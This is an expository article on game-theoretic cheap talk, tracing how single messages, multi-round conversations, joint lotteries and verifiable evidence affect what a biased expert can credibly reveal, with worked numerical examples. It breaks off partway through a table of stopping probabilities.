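# Multi-round cheap talk: what a longer conversation with a biased expert can reveal

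## The limit on what one message from a biased expert can convey (1982)

Cheap talk is communication that costs nothing, binds no one and cannot be checked. Much expert advice takes this form. *Multistage Information Transmission with Voluntary Monetary Transfer* (Sadakane, 2017) gives the examples of chief executives who consult management consultants, politicians who consult strategic planners and law-enforcement officers who hire informants. In each case, the expert knows something the decision-maker doesn't, and the two may want different decisions. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Sobel and Crawford, 1982) provides the standard model. Its main result is that when the expert's preferences differ from the decision-maker's by a known amount, a single message can credibly convey only coarse information. Much of the later literature is about whether a longer conversation can convey more.

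If both parties want the same thing, the expert can tell the truth and the decision-maker can believe it. If one party's gain is always the other's loss, the decision-maker has no reason to listen to any message. According to *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), the notes to an MIT economics course, Thomas Schelling noted this contrast in 1960, and interest in the cases between these two extremes led to the 1982 model.

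### The game

The game has two players, a sender (the expert) and a receiver. Chance draws a state, θ, from a distribution that both players know, but only the sender sees θ. Game theorists call a sender who has seen a particular state a "type", so type 0.3 is the sender who has seen that θ = 0.3. The sender sends a message, the receiver hears it and chooses an action, and the game ends. Each player's payoff depends on the state and the action but not directly on the message, which is why the talk is called cheap.

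The limit depends largely on three assumptions. First, the receiver cannot commit in advance to how she will respond to each message. If she could, the problem would be one of delegation, and Wolitzky notes that more outcomes would be achievable. Second, the sender cannot commit in advance to a disclosure policy. Third, every type of sender can send every message, so no message proves anything.

In equilibrium, each type of sender picks a message that leads to the action he likes best among those he can bring about. The receiver picks the best action for her given her beliefs, which follow from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule. Messages have no fixed meaning; each means only that the sender is one of the types who send it. Wolitzky shows that relabeling each message with the action it produces leaves the equilibrium intact. So the sender effectively chooses among actions, and the receiver's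 beliefs determine which ones are available.

A babbling equilibrium exists whatever the players' preferences. In it, the sender chooses his message without regard to the state, so the receiver learns nothing from it and does best to ignore it. Because she ignores it, he has no reason to prefer one message to another.

In the standard example, the uniform–quadratic case, the state θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The receiver wants the action to equal θ, and the sender wants it to equal θ + b, where the bias b is a positive constant. Each party's loss is the squared distance between the action and the one it prefers. Suppose b is 0.1 and the receiver believes every report. A sender who observes 0.3 would report 0.4 and get exactly the action he wants, and the same exaggeration would work for any state up to 0.9. If the receiver subtracted 0.1 from each report to correct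 for this, the sender would add another 0.1. No fixed discount removes the incentive to exaggerate, so full revelation, in which the receiver learns the exact state, is not an equilibrium for any positive bias.

This conclusion depends on the state varying continuously, which always lets the sender misreport it slightly. Wolitzky's example instead has four possible states (0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4). With a bias of 3/16, a sender in state 0 loses (3/16)² if he reports honestly and gets action 0, but would lose only (1/16)² if he claimed the state was 1/4, so he lies. If the bias were 1/8 or less, the smallest available lie would overshoot his preferred action by at least as much as the honest report's action falls short of it, and full revelation would still be possible.

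### Intervals instead of exact reports

Crawford and Sobel proved that, under standard assumptions on preferences, every equilibrium of the continuous game is a partition equilibrium, in which the range of states divides into intervals and the sender in effect reports only which interval contains the state. Babbling is the case with a single interval.

The reason is easiest to see in the uniform–quadratic case. For any two equilibrium actions, some type t is indifferent between them because its preferred action, t + b, lies exactly halfway. Types below t prefer the lower action and types above t prefer the higher one, so the types that induce each action form an interval. The receiver takes the lower action only when the state is at most t, so that action cannot exceed t and lies at least b below the halfway point. The higher action is equally far above the halfway point, so the two actions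 are at least 2b apart. Only finitely many actions with that spacing fit between 0 and 1.

The exact cutoffs follow from the same indifference. When the receiver learns only that the state lies in some interval, her best action is the midpoint. A type on the boundary between two intervals must find their midpoints equally good. If θₙ₋₁, θₙ and θₙ₊₁ are three successive cutoffs, this condition reduces to

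θₙ₊₁ − θₙ = (θₙ − θₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. The sender wants higher actions than the receiver does, so a report of a low state runs against his interest and can be fairly precise, while a report of a high state has to be vague.

The lengths must add up to 1. With N intervals, the lowest has length 1/N − 2(N−1)b, which is positive only if 2N(N−1)b is below 1. The largest N that meets this condition is the largest number of intervals any equilibrium can have. When b reaches 1/4 even two intervals fail the test, and from there upward babbling is the only equilibrium of the one-message game. The receiver's loss, meaning the expected squared distance between action and state, is

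1/(12N²) + b²(N²−1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N intervals were equally long. The second is the extra loss from their unequal lengths.

For b = 1/10, two intervals are possible, since 2·2·1·(1/10) = 0.4 is less than 1, but three are not, since 2·3·2·(1/10) = 1.2 is greater than 1. The cutoff is at 0.3. The sender says "low" when the state is below 0.3, and the receiver responds with 0.15. Otherwise he says "high" and she responds with 0.65. When the state is exactly 0.3, the sender's preferred response is 0.4, which is 0.25 away from both of hers, so he is indifferent between the two messages. The receiver's expected loss is 37/1200, or about 0.0308. Under babbling she would always choose 0.5 and her expected loss would be 1/12, or about 0.0833, so the two messages reduce it by more than 60 per cent.

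Crawford and Sobel's theorem also guarantees that whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, there is one with every smaller number of intervals. Their proof of existence contained mistakes that went uncorrected in print for decades. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, gave a counterexample to statements in the proof and then gave a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

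### Why both parties prefer the finer partition

With several equilibria available, one might expect the sender to favour vague ones and the receiver precise ones. Before the state is known, they agree. The sender's miss is the receiver's miss plus b, so his loss is

(θ + b − a)² = (θ − a)² + 2b(θ − a) + b²,

where a is the action. In equilibrium the receiver sets a equal to the average state given what she has heard. Her errors therefore average out to zero, and the middle term disappears in expectation. The sender's expected loss is the receiver's expected loss plus b², in every equilibrium. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, credit this relation to the 1982 paper and apply it also to conversations of many rounds, because nothing in it depends on how the receiver came by her information. It breaks down only if someone can force her to take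 an action other than her best one. For b = 1/10 the figures are:

| Outcome | Receiver's expected loss | Sender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Babbling | 0.0833 | 0.0933 |
| Two intervals | 0.0308 | 0.0408 |
| Full revelation (not an equilibrium) | 0 | 0.0100 |

The last row shows, a little surprisingly, that the sender himself would do best on average if he could commit to telling the exact truth, as Goltsman and colleagues point out. The temptation to exaggerate hurts him as much as it hurts the receiver. "The best equilibrium" is therefore unambiguous in this model, and the receiver's loss alone is enough to rank forms of conversation.

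The agreement holds only on average over states. Once the sender has seen the state, he may prefer an equilibrium that is worse on average. A sender who sees state 0.3 wants the action 0.4. Babbling gives him 0.5, for a loss of 0.01, while the two-interval equilibrium gives him a loss of 0.0625. A sender who sees state 0 prefers the two-interval equilibrium, because he wants 0.1 and babbling gives him 0.5.

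The literature uses the most informative equilibrium as its benchmark, but whether players would reach it is a separate question. The 1982 argument that they would was informal. Wolitzky describes a later test, from Chen, Kartik and Sobel in 2008, which discards any equilibrium in which type 0 would gain by proving his type if he could. Babbling at b = 1/10 fails this test because type 0 loses 0.16 under babbling but would lose only 0.01 if the receiver knew his type and chose 0. The two-interval equilibrium passes because the receiver chooses 0.15 for type 0, who then loses only 0.0025. In the uniform–quadratic case, only the equilibrium with the most intervals passes. Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022) restrict players to monotonic strategies and show that, under a regularity condition, only one equilibrium, an informative one, survives the repeated removal of dominated strategies, and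 that players who keep adjusting to each other's behaviour converge to it. These arguments make the benchmark reasonable, but they all rest on extra assumptions, and babbling remains an equilibrium of the original game.

### Does a second turn help?

A receiver who hears "high" and knows only that the state lies between 0.3 and 1 would naturally ask for more detail, but asking alone does not help. *Cheap Talk*, a survey article (Krishna and Morgan, 2018), lists more extensive communication among the ways a decision-maker can learn more from a biased expert, along with consulting additional experts and writing contracts.

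In the example, a finer report looks credible within the range from 0.3 to 1. The cutoff condition, applied to that range alone, splits it at 0.45 into intervals of length 0.15 and 0.55. The receiver would choose 0.375 after "lower part" and 0.725 after "upper part". Type 0.45 wants 0.55, which is halfway between those choices, so no type above 0.3 has a reason to misreport in the second turn.

The follow-up question gives some low types a reason to lie in the first turn. A sender of type 0.29 wants the receiver to choose 0.39. If he says "low", the receiver chooses 0.15. If he says "high" and then "lower part", the receiver chooses 0.375, which is close to what he wants. Every type between 0.1625 and 0.3 gains from this lie, so the receiver's interpretation of "high" is wrong. Moving the cutoffs cannot fix this, because a consistent set of answers would amount to an equilibrium partition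 with three intervals, and none exists when b = 1/10. The follow-up question would work if the sender did not expect it, but in equilibrium he knows the receiver's strategy and takes the second question into account when answering the first.

If only the sender speaks, a conversation of any length has the same equilibrium outcomes as a single message. Each sequence of messages leads the receiver to one belief and hence, with squared losses, to one best action. The sender learns nothing between his turns, so he can work out at the start which action each sequence produces and choose the sequence whose action he likes best. He makes the same choice among actions when he sends one message, so replacing each sequence with a single message of the same meaning changes neither player's incentives. Conversely, any one-message equilibrium can be extended to a longer conversation if the sender babbles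 in the remaining turns.

Sadakane states this result for the Crawford–Sobel model and contrasts it with two-sided talk, which can make both parties better off. *Straight Talk* (Chen, Goltsman and colleagues, 2017) gives an example in which the sender spreads a partition equilibrium over many rounds, and each interval is assigned a round in which he speaks up. If the conversation is certain to continue until he does, the outcome is the same as in the one-message game. A go-between who only relays the sender's words or withholds some of them is no more useful because, as Goltsman and colleagues observe, the sender could do either himself.

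Letting the receiver speak between the sender's turns does not help either if the sender can predict what she will say. If she asks a fixed question, or chooses each question from his last answer by a fixed rule, he can still work out which final action each sequence of answers leads to. For the extra turns to help, the conversation must include something he cannot foresee when he gives his first answer, such as a random draw that the two parties make together and that decides whether he can say more. Each first answer then leads to a lottery over actions instead of a single action, and the argument that reduced many turns to one no longer holds.

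## Long conversations when the state takes finitely many values (1968–2003)

Two parties who don't trust each other can make a random draw that neither controls just by talking. Suppose the sender and the receiver each name a whole number from 0 to 8 at the same moment. They add the numbers and, if the sum is 9 or more, subtract 9. If the result is below 4, the conversation stops; otherwise it goes on. When both pick their numbers at random, all nine results are equally likely, so the conversation stops with probability 4/9.

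Neither party can shift these odds alone. If the sender always names 5, the receiver's nine possible numbers, from 0 to 8, give the results 5, 6, 7, 8, 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. Each result still appears exactly once, and four of the nine still stop the conversation. The odds are the same whatever number he names, as long as she picks hers at random, and the same is true with the roles reversed. Since neither can gain by deviating, random choice by both is an equilibrium, even if one badly wants to stop and the other badly wants to go on. Game theorists call this procedure a jointly controlled lottery. Changing the range of numbers and the cutoff gives other odds.

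The parties have to speak simultaneously, because if the receiver heard the sender's number first, she could choose hers to produce whichever result she liked. Two people who can only speak in turn could write their numbers down, seal them and open them together. Forges and Koessler (*Long Persuasion Games*, 2006) describe a simpler version for a fair draw, in which each party announces a or b, and the result is heads if the letters match and tails if they differ.

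### From repeated games to conversation

Robert Aumann, Michael Maschler and Richard Stearns introduced these lotteries in 1968, in a report for the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. They studied repeated games of incomplete information, in which two players play the same game over and over but only one knows which payoffs apply. Each player cares about the average payoff over an infinitely long run, and as Amitai (1996) notes in *Cheap-Talk with Incomplete Information on Both Sides*, what happens in any finite number of periods does not affect that average. The players can therefore use their early moves as cheap talk. The informed player can hint at the state by choosing one move or another, and the two can randomize simultaneously to make a joint draw.

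In 1985 Sergiu Hart characterized the equilibria of these games with one informed player, and the following year he and Aumann worked out the underlying geometry. Forges (1990), in *Equilibria with Communication in a Job Market Example*, applied the idea to plain talk before a single decision. A job applicant talks to an employer, who must decide whether to hire the applicant and for which position. Forges constructed some equilibrium payoffs that require at least two rounds of signalling and others that require a conversation with no deadline. Aumann and Hart (2003), in *Long Cheap Talk*, then characterized the equilibrium payoffs of every two-person game with one better-informed player and unlimited time to talk.

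### An example with three states

The gain from a longer conversation is easiest to see in a small game with three equally likely states, where the receiver chooses among six actions. Each cell gives the sender's payoff and then the receiver's.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 1, 10 | 3, 8 | 0, 5 | 3, 0 | 1, −8 | 2, 0 |
| State 2 | 1, −8 | 3, 0 | 0, 5 | 3, 8 | 1, 10 | 2, 0 |
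| State 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 8 |

A receiver who knew the state would choose A in state 1, E in state 2 and F in state 3. Sender types 1 and 2 have identical payoffs. They like B and D best and prefer F to A or E. Type 3 cares only about getting F.

One message can't sustain full revelation. If the receiver believed every report, type 1 would get a payoff of 1 by telling the truth and 2 by claiming the state is 3. Type 2 has the same incentive to lie.

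With one message, the best outcome the receiver can get has the sender reveal state 3 but report states 1 and 2 imprecisely. In state 1 he says "probably 1" with probability 4/5 and "probably 2" with probability 1/5, and in state 2 he reverses these odds. After "probably 1" the receiver puts probability 4/5 on state 1. Action B then gives her 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, and action A gives her 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 8 = 6.4, so she is willing to choose B. After "probably 2" she is willing to choose D. In states 1 and 2, the sender gets 3 from either vague message and only 2 from claiming state 3, so he has no reason to deviate. The receiver gets 8 in state 3 and 6.4 on average in each of the others, for an overall average of 104/15, or about 6.93.

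No other one-message equilibrium gives her more. Suppose first that type 3 always gets F. Types 1 and 2 could then get 2 by imitating him, so their own messages must be worth at least 2 to them. Unless they too end up with F, which is worth nothing to her in their states, she must sometimes choose B or D. She is willing to do so only if she puts at most 4/5 on the more likely of the two states, which caps her payoff at 6.4. Now suppose that type 3 does not always get F. Then after any message he sends, some other action is at least as good for her as F. Her payoff is therefore no higher than if she never chose F after those messages. She would then get nothing in state 3 and at most 10 in the other states, for an average of at most 20/3, or about 6.67.

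A longer conversation gets her to 8. It has three stages: signalling, compromising and signalling again.

1. The sender says whether the state is 3. If he says it is, the receiver chooses F.
2. If he says it isn't, the two hold a fair jointly controlled lottery.
3. On heads, the sender says exactly which of states 1 and 2 is true, and the receiver chooses A or E. On tails, he gives a vague report that points to the true state with probability 3/4, and she chooses B or D.

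We can check the incentives by working backwards from the end. On heads, types 1 and 2 get 1 whichever state they name, so they are willing to tell the truth. On tails, they get 3 from either vague report. If the receiver believes state 1 has probability 3/4, she expects 6 from B, 5.5 from A and 5 from C, so she chooses B. Before the lottery, types 1 and 2 therefore expect (1 + 3)/2 = 2, the same as they would get by claiming state 3. Type 3 gets 2 by admitting his state and 0 by denying it. The receiver gets 8 in state 3 and expects (10 + 6)/2 = 8 in each of the other two. If the vague report were right with probability 4/5 instead of 3/4, she would expect slightly more, about 8.13.

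The order of the stages matters. If the lottery came first and landed on heads, types 1 and 2 would know that denying state 3 meant getting 1, so they would claim state 3. Instead, they deny state 3 before they know the result. If the coin then lands on heads, they would like to take back the denial, but the receiver has already ruled out state 3 and ignores any later claim that it is the true state.

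The sender and receiver also have to run the lottery jointly. A sender who tossed the coin in private would always report tails, since tails gives him 3 instead of 1. A receiver who tossed it in private would always report heads, since heads gives her 10 instead of 6, and a sender who expected this would claim state 3 at the outset. The receiver also cannot raise the chance of heads, λ, above 1/2, because types 1 and 2 expect λ + 3(1 − λ) = 3 − 2λ, which would then be less than 2.

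Only the receiver gains from the longer conversation here. Types 1 and 2 get 2, down from 3 in the receiver's best one-message equilibrium. So the sender and receiver don't always agree on the best equilibrium, as they do in the uniform–quadratic case.

### The general theorem

Aumann and Hart's theorem describes all such conversations. It tracks three things as the talk goes on: the receiver's belief p = (p¹, …, pᴷ), which gives the probability of each of the K states; the sender's expected payoffs a = (a¹, …, aᴷ), one for each type; and the receiver's expected payoff β.

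The conversation can end at a point (a, β, p) if the receiver has a best response to the belief p that gives her β and gives each type k his aᵏ. This response may be a random choice among equally good actions. If the receiver has already ruled out a type, his aᵏ may be higher than what he would get at this point, because it is enough that he wouldn't gain by coming there.

Only two kinds of step can occur before the end:

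- In a signalling step the sender's message changes p, while a stays fixed. A type who sometimes sends one message and sometimes another must expect the same from both, or he would always send the better one.
- In a lottery step a changes, while p stays fixed. The parties randomize without regard to the state, so the receiver learns nothing about it, but the result can be good or bad news for the sender. He accepts the bad results because he can't influence the draw.

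The receiver's payoff β may change in either kind of step. In both, today's values equal the average of tomorrow's. For beliefs this follows from Bayes' rule, and for payoffs it is simply what "expected" means. In symbols,

E[(aₜ₊₁, βₜ₊₁, pₜ₊₁) | history up to t] = (aₜ, βₜ, pₜ), with either aₜ₊₁ = aₜ or pₜ₊₁ = pₜ.

A random sequence with the averaging property is a martingale. Aumann and Hart call a martingale that also meets the second condition a dimartingale. They prove that a and β are equilibrium payoffs of the long conversation at the prior p exactly when (a, β, p) is the starting point of a dimartingale that converges to the set of possible endings. The set of all such starting points is called the di-span of the endings.

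The three-state example traces out a short dimartingale:

| Point in the conversation | Belief p | Sender's payoffs a | Receiver's payoff β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | (2, 2, 2) | 8 |
| After "it is 3" (end) | (0, 0, 1) | (2, 2, 2) | 8 |
| After "it is not 3" | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (2, 2, 2) | 8 |
| Lottery lands on heads | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | 10 |
| Lottery lands on tails | (1/2, 1/2, 0) | (3, 3, 2) | 6 |
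| Heads, then "1" (end) | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 2) | 10 |
| Tails, then "probably 1" (end) | (3/4, 1/4, 0) | (3, 3, 2) | 6 |

The sender's payoffs stay fixed in the first and third steps, and the belief stays fixed in the second. Under the allowance, type 3's entry can stay at 2 after he has been ruled out, even though he would really get 0 there. A single message corresponds to a single signalling step, so it can reach only endings that share one list of sender payoffs. Full revelation needs (1, 1) for the first two types in states 1 and 2 but at least (2, 2) in state 3, so a single step cannot achieve it.

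The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions. The parties can send messages simultaneously, both see every message, delay does not reduce payoffs, and there is no deadline. The conversation might never end, and Vida and Forges (2011), in *Implementation of Communication Equilibria by Correlated Cheap Talk*, explain that Aumann and Hart handle this case by letting the players decide "at infinity". Amitai reports that two distinct messages are enough when only one party is informed, because longer words can be spelled out over several rounds. He shows that when both parties are informed, for any number n there are equilibrium payoffs that require at least n possible messages.

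Crawford and Sobel's model has a continuous state, so it falls outside these assumptions, and Krishna and Morgan needed a separate construction to apply joint lotteries to it in 2004. In the job-market example, Forges found that a mediator could bring about payoffs that no plain conversation could, however long.

### Why some conversations can have no deadline

The three-state conversation ends after three stages. Forges's stronger result concerns payoffs that the parties can't reach in any fixed number of rounds. Vida and Forges trace this result to techniques that Hart, and then Aumann and Hart, had developed for repeated games. A configuration of four points, known from 1986 work on the geometry behind those techniques, shows how a deadline can limit the payoffs the parties can reach.

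Suppose a conversation can end at four points, written as (belief that the state is 1, sender's payoff): (0.2, 2), (0.6, 1), (0.8, 3) and (0.4, 4). (This is a diagram; a full game would need a separate payoff for each type.) No two points have the same belief or the same payoff, so no single step can lead to a choice between two endings.

The parties start at (0.4, 2), which is not an ending, and go round a loop:

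- The sender gives a signal. The payoff stays at 2, and the belief moves to 0.2, where the conversation ends, or to 0.6.
- From (0.6, 2) they hold a fair lottery. The payoff moves to 1, where the conversation ends, or to 3.
- From (0.6, 3) the sender gives another signal. The belief moves to 0.8, where the conversation ends, or to 0.4.
- From (0.4, 3) they hold another fair lottery. The payoff moves to 4, where the conversation ends, or to 2, which brings them back to the start.

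Every step ends the conversation with probability 1/2 and respects the averaging rule. The talk lasts two steps on average, and the chance that it is still going after ten is less than one in a thousand. Yet the parties can't set a limit on its length, even a very distant one. If round 100 had to be the last, it would have to lead from some point directly to endings. Since no two endings line up, round 100 couldn't change anything, and the parties would already have to be at an ending after round 99. The same argument applies to round 99 and every round before it, so the parties would have to start at an ending.

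### Holding back evidence

In all of these conversations, the sender can't prove what he says. Forges and Koessler ask what changes if he has evidence, such as a document, that he can show or withhold but can't forge. They find that he can gain by waiting to show it.

Their example has two equally likely states and five actions, here labelled V to Z. Each cell again gives the sender's payoff first.

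| | V | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | 5, 0 | 3, 4 | 0, 7 | 4, 9 | 2, 10 |
| State 2 | 1, 10 | 3, 9 | 0, 7 | 5, 4 | 6, 0 |

Without evidence, talk is useless, and the receiver chooses X, which gives her 7 and the sender 0. If she believed his reports, she would choose Z when he reported state 1 and V when he reported state 2. Truthful reports would then make both better off than X does, but in state 1 the sender would rather claim state 2 and get 5, and in state 2 he would rather claim state 1 and get 6. Forges and Koessler point out that neither an unlimited conversation nor a mediator can help here.

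If the sender can prove the state in a single message, there is an equilibrium in which he always does so. Type 1 gets 2, type 2 gets 1 and the receiver gets 10. If he shows nothing, she chooses X, so he has nothing to gain by withholding the proof. The sender prefers another one-message equilibrium, in which type 1 shows his proof a third of the time, type 2 never does, and the receiver mixes between W and X when she sees no proof. Both types get 2.

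With several rounds, both types can get 3. The sender first makes an unproven claim about the state, which is correct with probability 3/4. If he points to state 2, the receiver chooses W, which gives him 3 in either state. If he points to state 1, they hold a fair jointly controlled lottery. On heads, the talk ends and she chooses Y, worth 4 to type 1 and 5 to type 2. On tails, he must produce his proof, and she chooses Z or V, worth 2 to type 1 and 1 to type 2. Each type expects 3 from the lottery, the same as from pointing to state 2, so both are willing to randomize their first claim with the required probabilities. If he stays silent after tails, she chooses X and he gets nothing.

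An earlier version of the paper by Forges and Koessler gives the receiver's expected payoff as 133/16, or about 8.31. This is more than the 7 she gets without evidence and the 7.5 she gets when type 1 shows his proof a third of the time, but well below the 10 she gets when the sender proves the state immediately. Compared with full proof at the start, the longer conversation benefits the sender at the receiver's expense, the opposite of its effect in the three-state game.

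### When more rounds add nothing

A lottery helps only if different types value its possible outcomes differently, or are at least indifferent where the plan needs them to be. If every type wants the receiver to do more of the same thing, they all send whatever message achieves it, and she learns nothing from it.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov (2025) study a case of this kind in *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps*. Members of two groups meet, and each chooses peace or conflict. A normal group prefers peace if it is confident enough that the other side will choose it too, while a bad group always chooses conflict. One side can send a message before they choose. The paper is mainly about costly messages, which can make conflict less likely to start, but it also considers free ones. Every type of sender wants the receiver to be more peaceful, because a normal sender benefits from a peaceful partner and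 a bad one from an easy victim. If one free message made the receiver more peaceful than another, every type would send it, so free messages carry no information.

The argument is sound for one message from one side. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov extend it to any finite number of free messages that the two sides take turns sending, arguing that every type prefers the conversation that leads to the most cooperation. This step is less secure, because a sender chooses only his own messages, not the whole conversation. When the receiver's replies are uncertain, the sender is choosing among lotteries, and types who rank sure outcomes the same way can rank lotteries differently.

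The model's payoffs allow for this. Let mutual peace be worth 1, mutual conflict 0, attacking a peaceful opponent 1/2, and being attacked while peaceful −1. Suppose first that a normal receiver is peaceful with probability 1/2. Suppose instead that a conversation makes him certain to be peaceful 40 per cent of the time and certain to attack otherwise. A normal sender can respond to what he learns from the conversation, so the second case is worth 0.4 to him and the first only 0.25. A bad sender gets 0.25 from the first and 0.2 from the second. A shared preference for cooperation therefore isn't enough to rule out an informative equilibrium, though the example doesn't show that one exists. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov remark, citing earlier work by Baliga and Sjöström, that a short free reply from the receiver could make talk informative, which is hard to reconcile with their general claim.

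Ties are another exception, because a common ranking blocks communication only when different responses give the sender different payoffs. In the three-state game, types 1 and 2 rank all six actions identically, but the sender can still reveal which of the two it is because both types are indifferent between A and E.

Bargaining over a price looks like a case of common interest among types, since every buyer wants to pay less. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser (2026), in *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade*, consider a seller with a private cost and a buyer with a private value, who talk in turn for any fixed number of rounds before the seller posts a price. In one example the buyer's value is $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities 0.05, 0.30 and 0.65, and the seller's cost is $40 or $0, with probabilities 0.4 and 0.6. Without talk she posts $50 at either cost. The buyer might propose to say "A" if his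 value is $100 or $10 and "B" if it is $50. After "A" she would charge $100 if her cost is high and $10 if it is low, and after "B" she would charge $50. If he kept to this, both would gain on average. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying "B" and expects to gain 0.6 × $40 = $24 by saying "A", so he would not keep to the proposal.

A general proof is harder than the example suggests because the buyer doesn't know the seller's cost, which also weakens the conflict result. Each message therefore leads to a lottery over prices, and buyers can rank these lotteries differently. A buyer who values the good at $100 prefers a sure price of $50 to a 30 per cent chance of paying $10 and otherwise getting nothing, while a buyer who values it at $50 prefers the gamble. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser show that buyers can't disagree in this way in equilibrium when there is only one good.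 In the last round of talk, there is always one message whose lottery is at least as good for every buyer as that of any other message. By sending a different message, a buyer in effect tells the seller that his value is too low for a high-cost seller to trade with him. Ignoring these other messages changes nobody's expected payoff, and working backwards, one can discard every earlier round too, so with one good, any amount of talk is equivalent to none.

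The theorem covers haggling in which the parties take turns. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser exclude simultaneous messages and public random draws, and they acknowledge that this weakens the impossibility result. The theorem leaves open whether a jointly controlled lottery could help.

The result also depends on there being a single good. Suppose a dealer has one car, red or blue, which costs her nothing. One kind of buyer would pay $90 for either colour, another would pay $60 for red only, and a third would pay $60 for blue only. The three kinds are equally likely. Without talk she charges $60 and earns $40 on average. If she can first ask the buyer whether he is the kind who wants only blue, she earns $45. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser build a larger version with six possible goods and nine kinds of buyer, in which the useful question depends on which pair of goods the seller's good belongs to.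 With one round of talk from the buyer, the seller earns at most $42.50 in any equilibrium without randomization. With two rounds, in which she first names the pair and the buyer then answers the question that fits it, she earns $45. She has no reason to name the wrong pair, because she would then learn nothing from the buyer's answer about his value for the good she has, and would earn only $40.

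## Two rounds of talk in the Crawford–Sobel model (2004)

In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) brought joint lotteries into Crawford and Sobel's model. In their version, the expert and the decision-maker first meet face to face, and the expert then sends a written report. They found that in almost all cases some equilibrium of this longer game leaves both parties better off on average than any one-message equilibrium. The meeting can help even when the bias is so large that a single message would convey nothing.

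Penn State's *Collaborative Research*, a summary of the research project of the same name, stresses that the meeting makes the expert's advice more informative even though the decision-maker knows nothing that he doesn't. She contributes her half of a jointly controlled lottery, which decides whether he will get to say more.

### A follow-up question that may never come

When the bias is 1/10, some low types have a reason to say "high" if they know a follow-up question is coming. Krishna and Morgan address this by leaving the sender unsure, when he gives his first answer, whether a second question will come.

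Wolitzky gives an equilibrium of this kind for b = 1/10. It runs as follows:

1. In the meeting, the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.2. He and the receiver also hold a joint lottery, which comes out "stop" with probability 4/9 and "go on" with probability 5/9. (The nine-number draw described earlier has exactly these odds.)
2. If he said "below", the receiver chooses 0.1, whatever the lottery's result.
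3. If he said "above" and the lottery came out "stop", she chooses 0.6.
4. If he said "above" and the lottery came out "go on", he reports whether the state is below or above 0.4, and she chooses 0.3 or 0.7.

Each of the receiver's actions is the midpoint of the range in which she believes the state lies, so she has no better choice. For the sender, we need to check two cutoffs, 0.4 and 0.2. Type 0.4 wants the action 0.5, which is 0.2 away from both 0.3 and 0.7, so he is indifferent about which written report to send. Type 0.2 wants 0.3. If he says "below", he gets 0.1, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. If he says "above", he has a 4/9 chance of getting 0.6, for a loss of 0.3² = 0.09, and a 5/9 chance of getting 0.3, for no loss. His expected loss is 4/9 × 0.09 = 0.04, the same as if he says "below".

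The remaining types then fall into line. When a sender with squared losses faces a random action, his expected loss is

variance of the action + (average action − his preferred action)².

The variance is the same for every type. A higher state raises the sender's preferred action, which makes the option with the higher average action relatively more attractive. Since type 0.2 is indifferent, all lower types prefer "below" and all higher types prefer "above". Type 0.1, for example, loses 0.01 by saying "below" and would lose about 0.077 by saying "above". For type 0.3 the figures are 0.09 and 0.023.

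The receiver's loss depends on how the lottery comes out:

| | Intervals the receiver can tell apart | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery says "stop" | 0–0.2, 0.2–1 | 0.0433 |
| Lottery says "go on" | 0–0.2, 0.2–0.4, 0.4–1 | 0.0193 |
| Average over the lottery | | 0.0300 |
| Best one-message equilibrium | 0–0.3, 0.3–1 | 0.0308 |

The conversation is thus a lottery between two partitions, one worse than the one-message equilibrium and one much better. Neither could be an equilibrium by itself, because type 0.2 would strictly prefer to say "below" if the talk always stopped and "above" if it always went on. The lottery mixes the two cases in the proportion that makes him indifferent.

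The reduction is small, about 2.7 per cent of the receiver's loss, but Goltsman and colleagues later proved that no conversation, however long, can do better at this bias. The sender's expected loss falls by the same amount, since it always exceeds the receiver's by b². Some sender types still do worse than in the one-message equilibrium. The expected loss of type 0.2 rises from 0.0225 to 0.04, while that of type 0.3 falls from 0.0625 to 0.023.

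As in the three-state game, the lottery must not come before the first answer. If a sender of type 0.2 already knew that the talk would continue, he would say "above" and get his 0.3.

### Why the risk deters exaggeration

Claiming a high state gives type 0.2 an average action closer to the 0.3 he wants. If he says "above" and later "below 0.4", the average action is 4/9 × 0.6 + 5/9 × 0.3, or about 0.433, which is 0.133 too high. If he says "below", the action is 0.1, which is 0.2 too low. He would exaggerate if he could get 0.433 for certain, because he would lose only 0.018. But the action is uncertain, and its variance of 0.022 raises his expected loss to 0.04, the same as his loss from saying "below", so he gains nothing by exaggerating.

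The two-round scheme works because a sender with squared losses is risk-averse. His loss from a miss of 0.3 is nine times his loss from a miss of 0.1, so a moderate chance of a big miss is enough to deter him. If his loss were instead the plain distance between the action and the one he wants, and the receiver's loss stayed the same, the one-message equilibrium would not change, because it depends only on which of two actions is nearer. But in the two-round scheme, type 0.2 would lose 0.2 by saying "below" and 0.3 times the stopping probability by saying "above", so the lottery would have to stop the talk two times in three to make these equal. The receiver's loss would then be 0.0353, worse than with one message. Moving the cutoffs doesn't help at this bias, since every choice that uses the lottery still leaves her worse off than the single message does.

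According to Wolitzky, when losses grow faster than the distance, the risk of being cut off hurts extreme types most, so they reveal early that they are extreme to avoid it. The remaining types can then say more if the lottery allows it. In the example, the types who reveal themselves early are at the bottom. Type 0 wants 0.1 and gets it by saying "below". If he said "above", his expected loss would be 0.133.

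### Other odds and other biases

The odds need not be 4/9. The equilibrium has to satisfy two indifference conditions, one at each cutoff, but it has three adjustable parts, namely the two cutoffs and the stopping probability. The parties can therefore use a range of odds, with cutoffs to match. For b = 1/10:

| Stopping probability | First cutoff | Second cutoff | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
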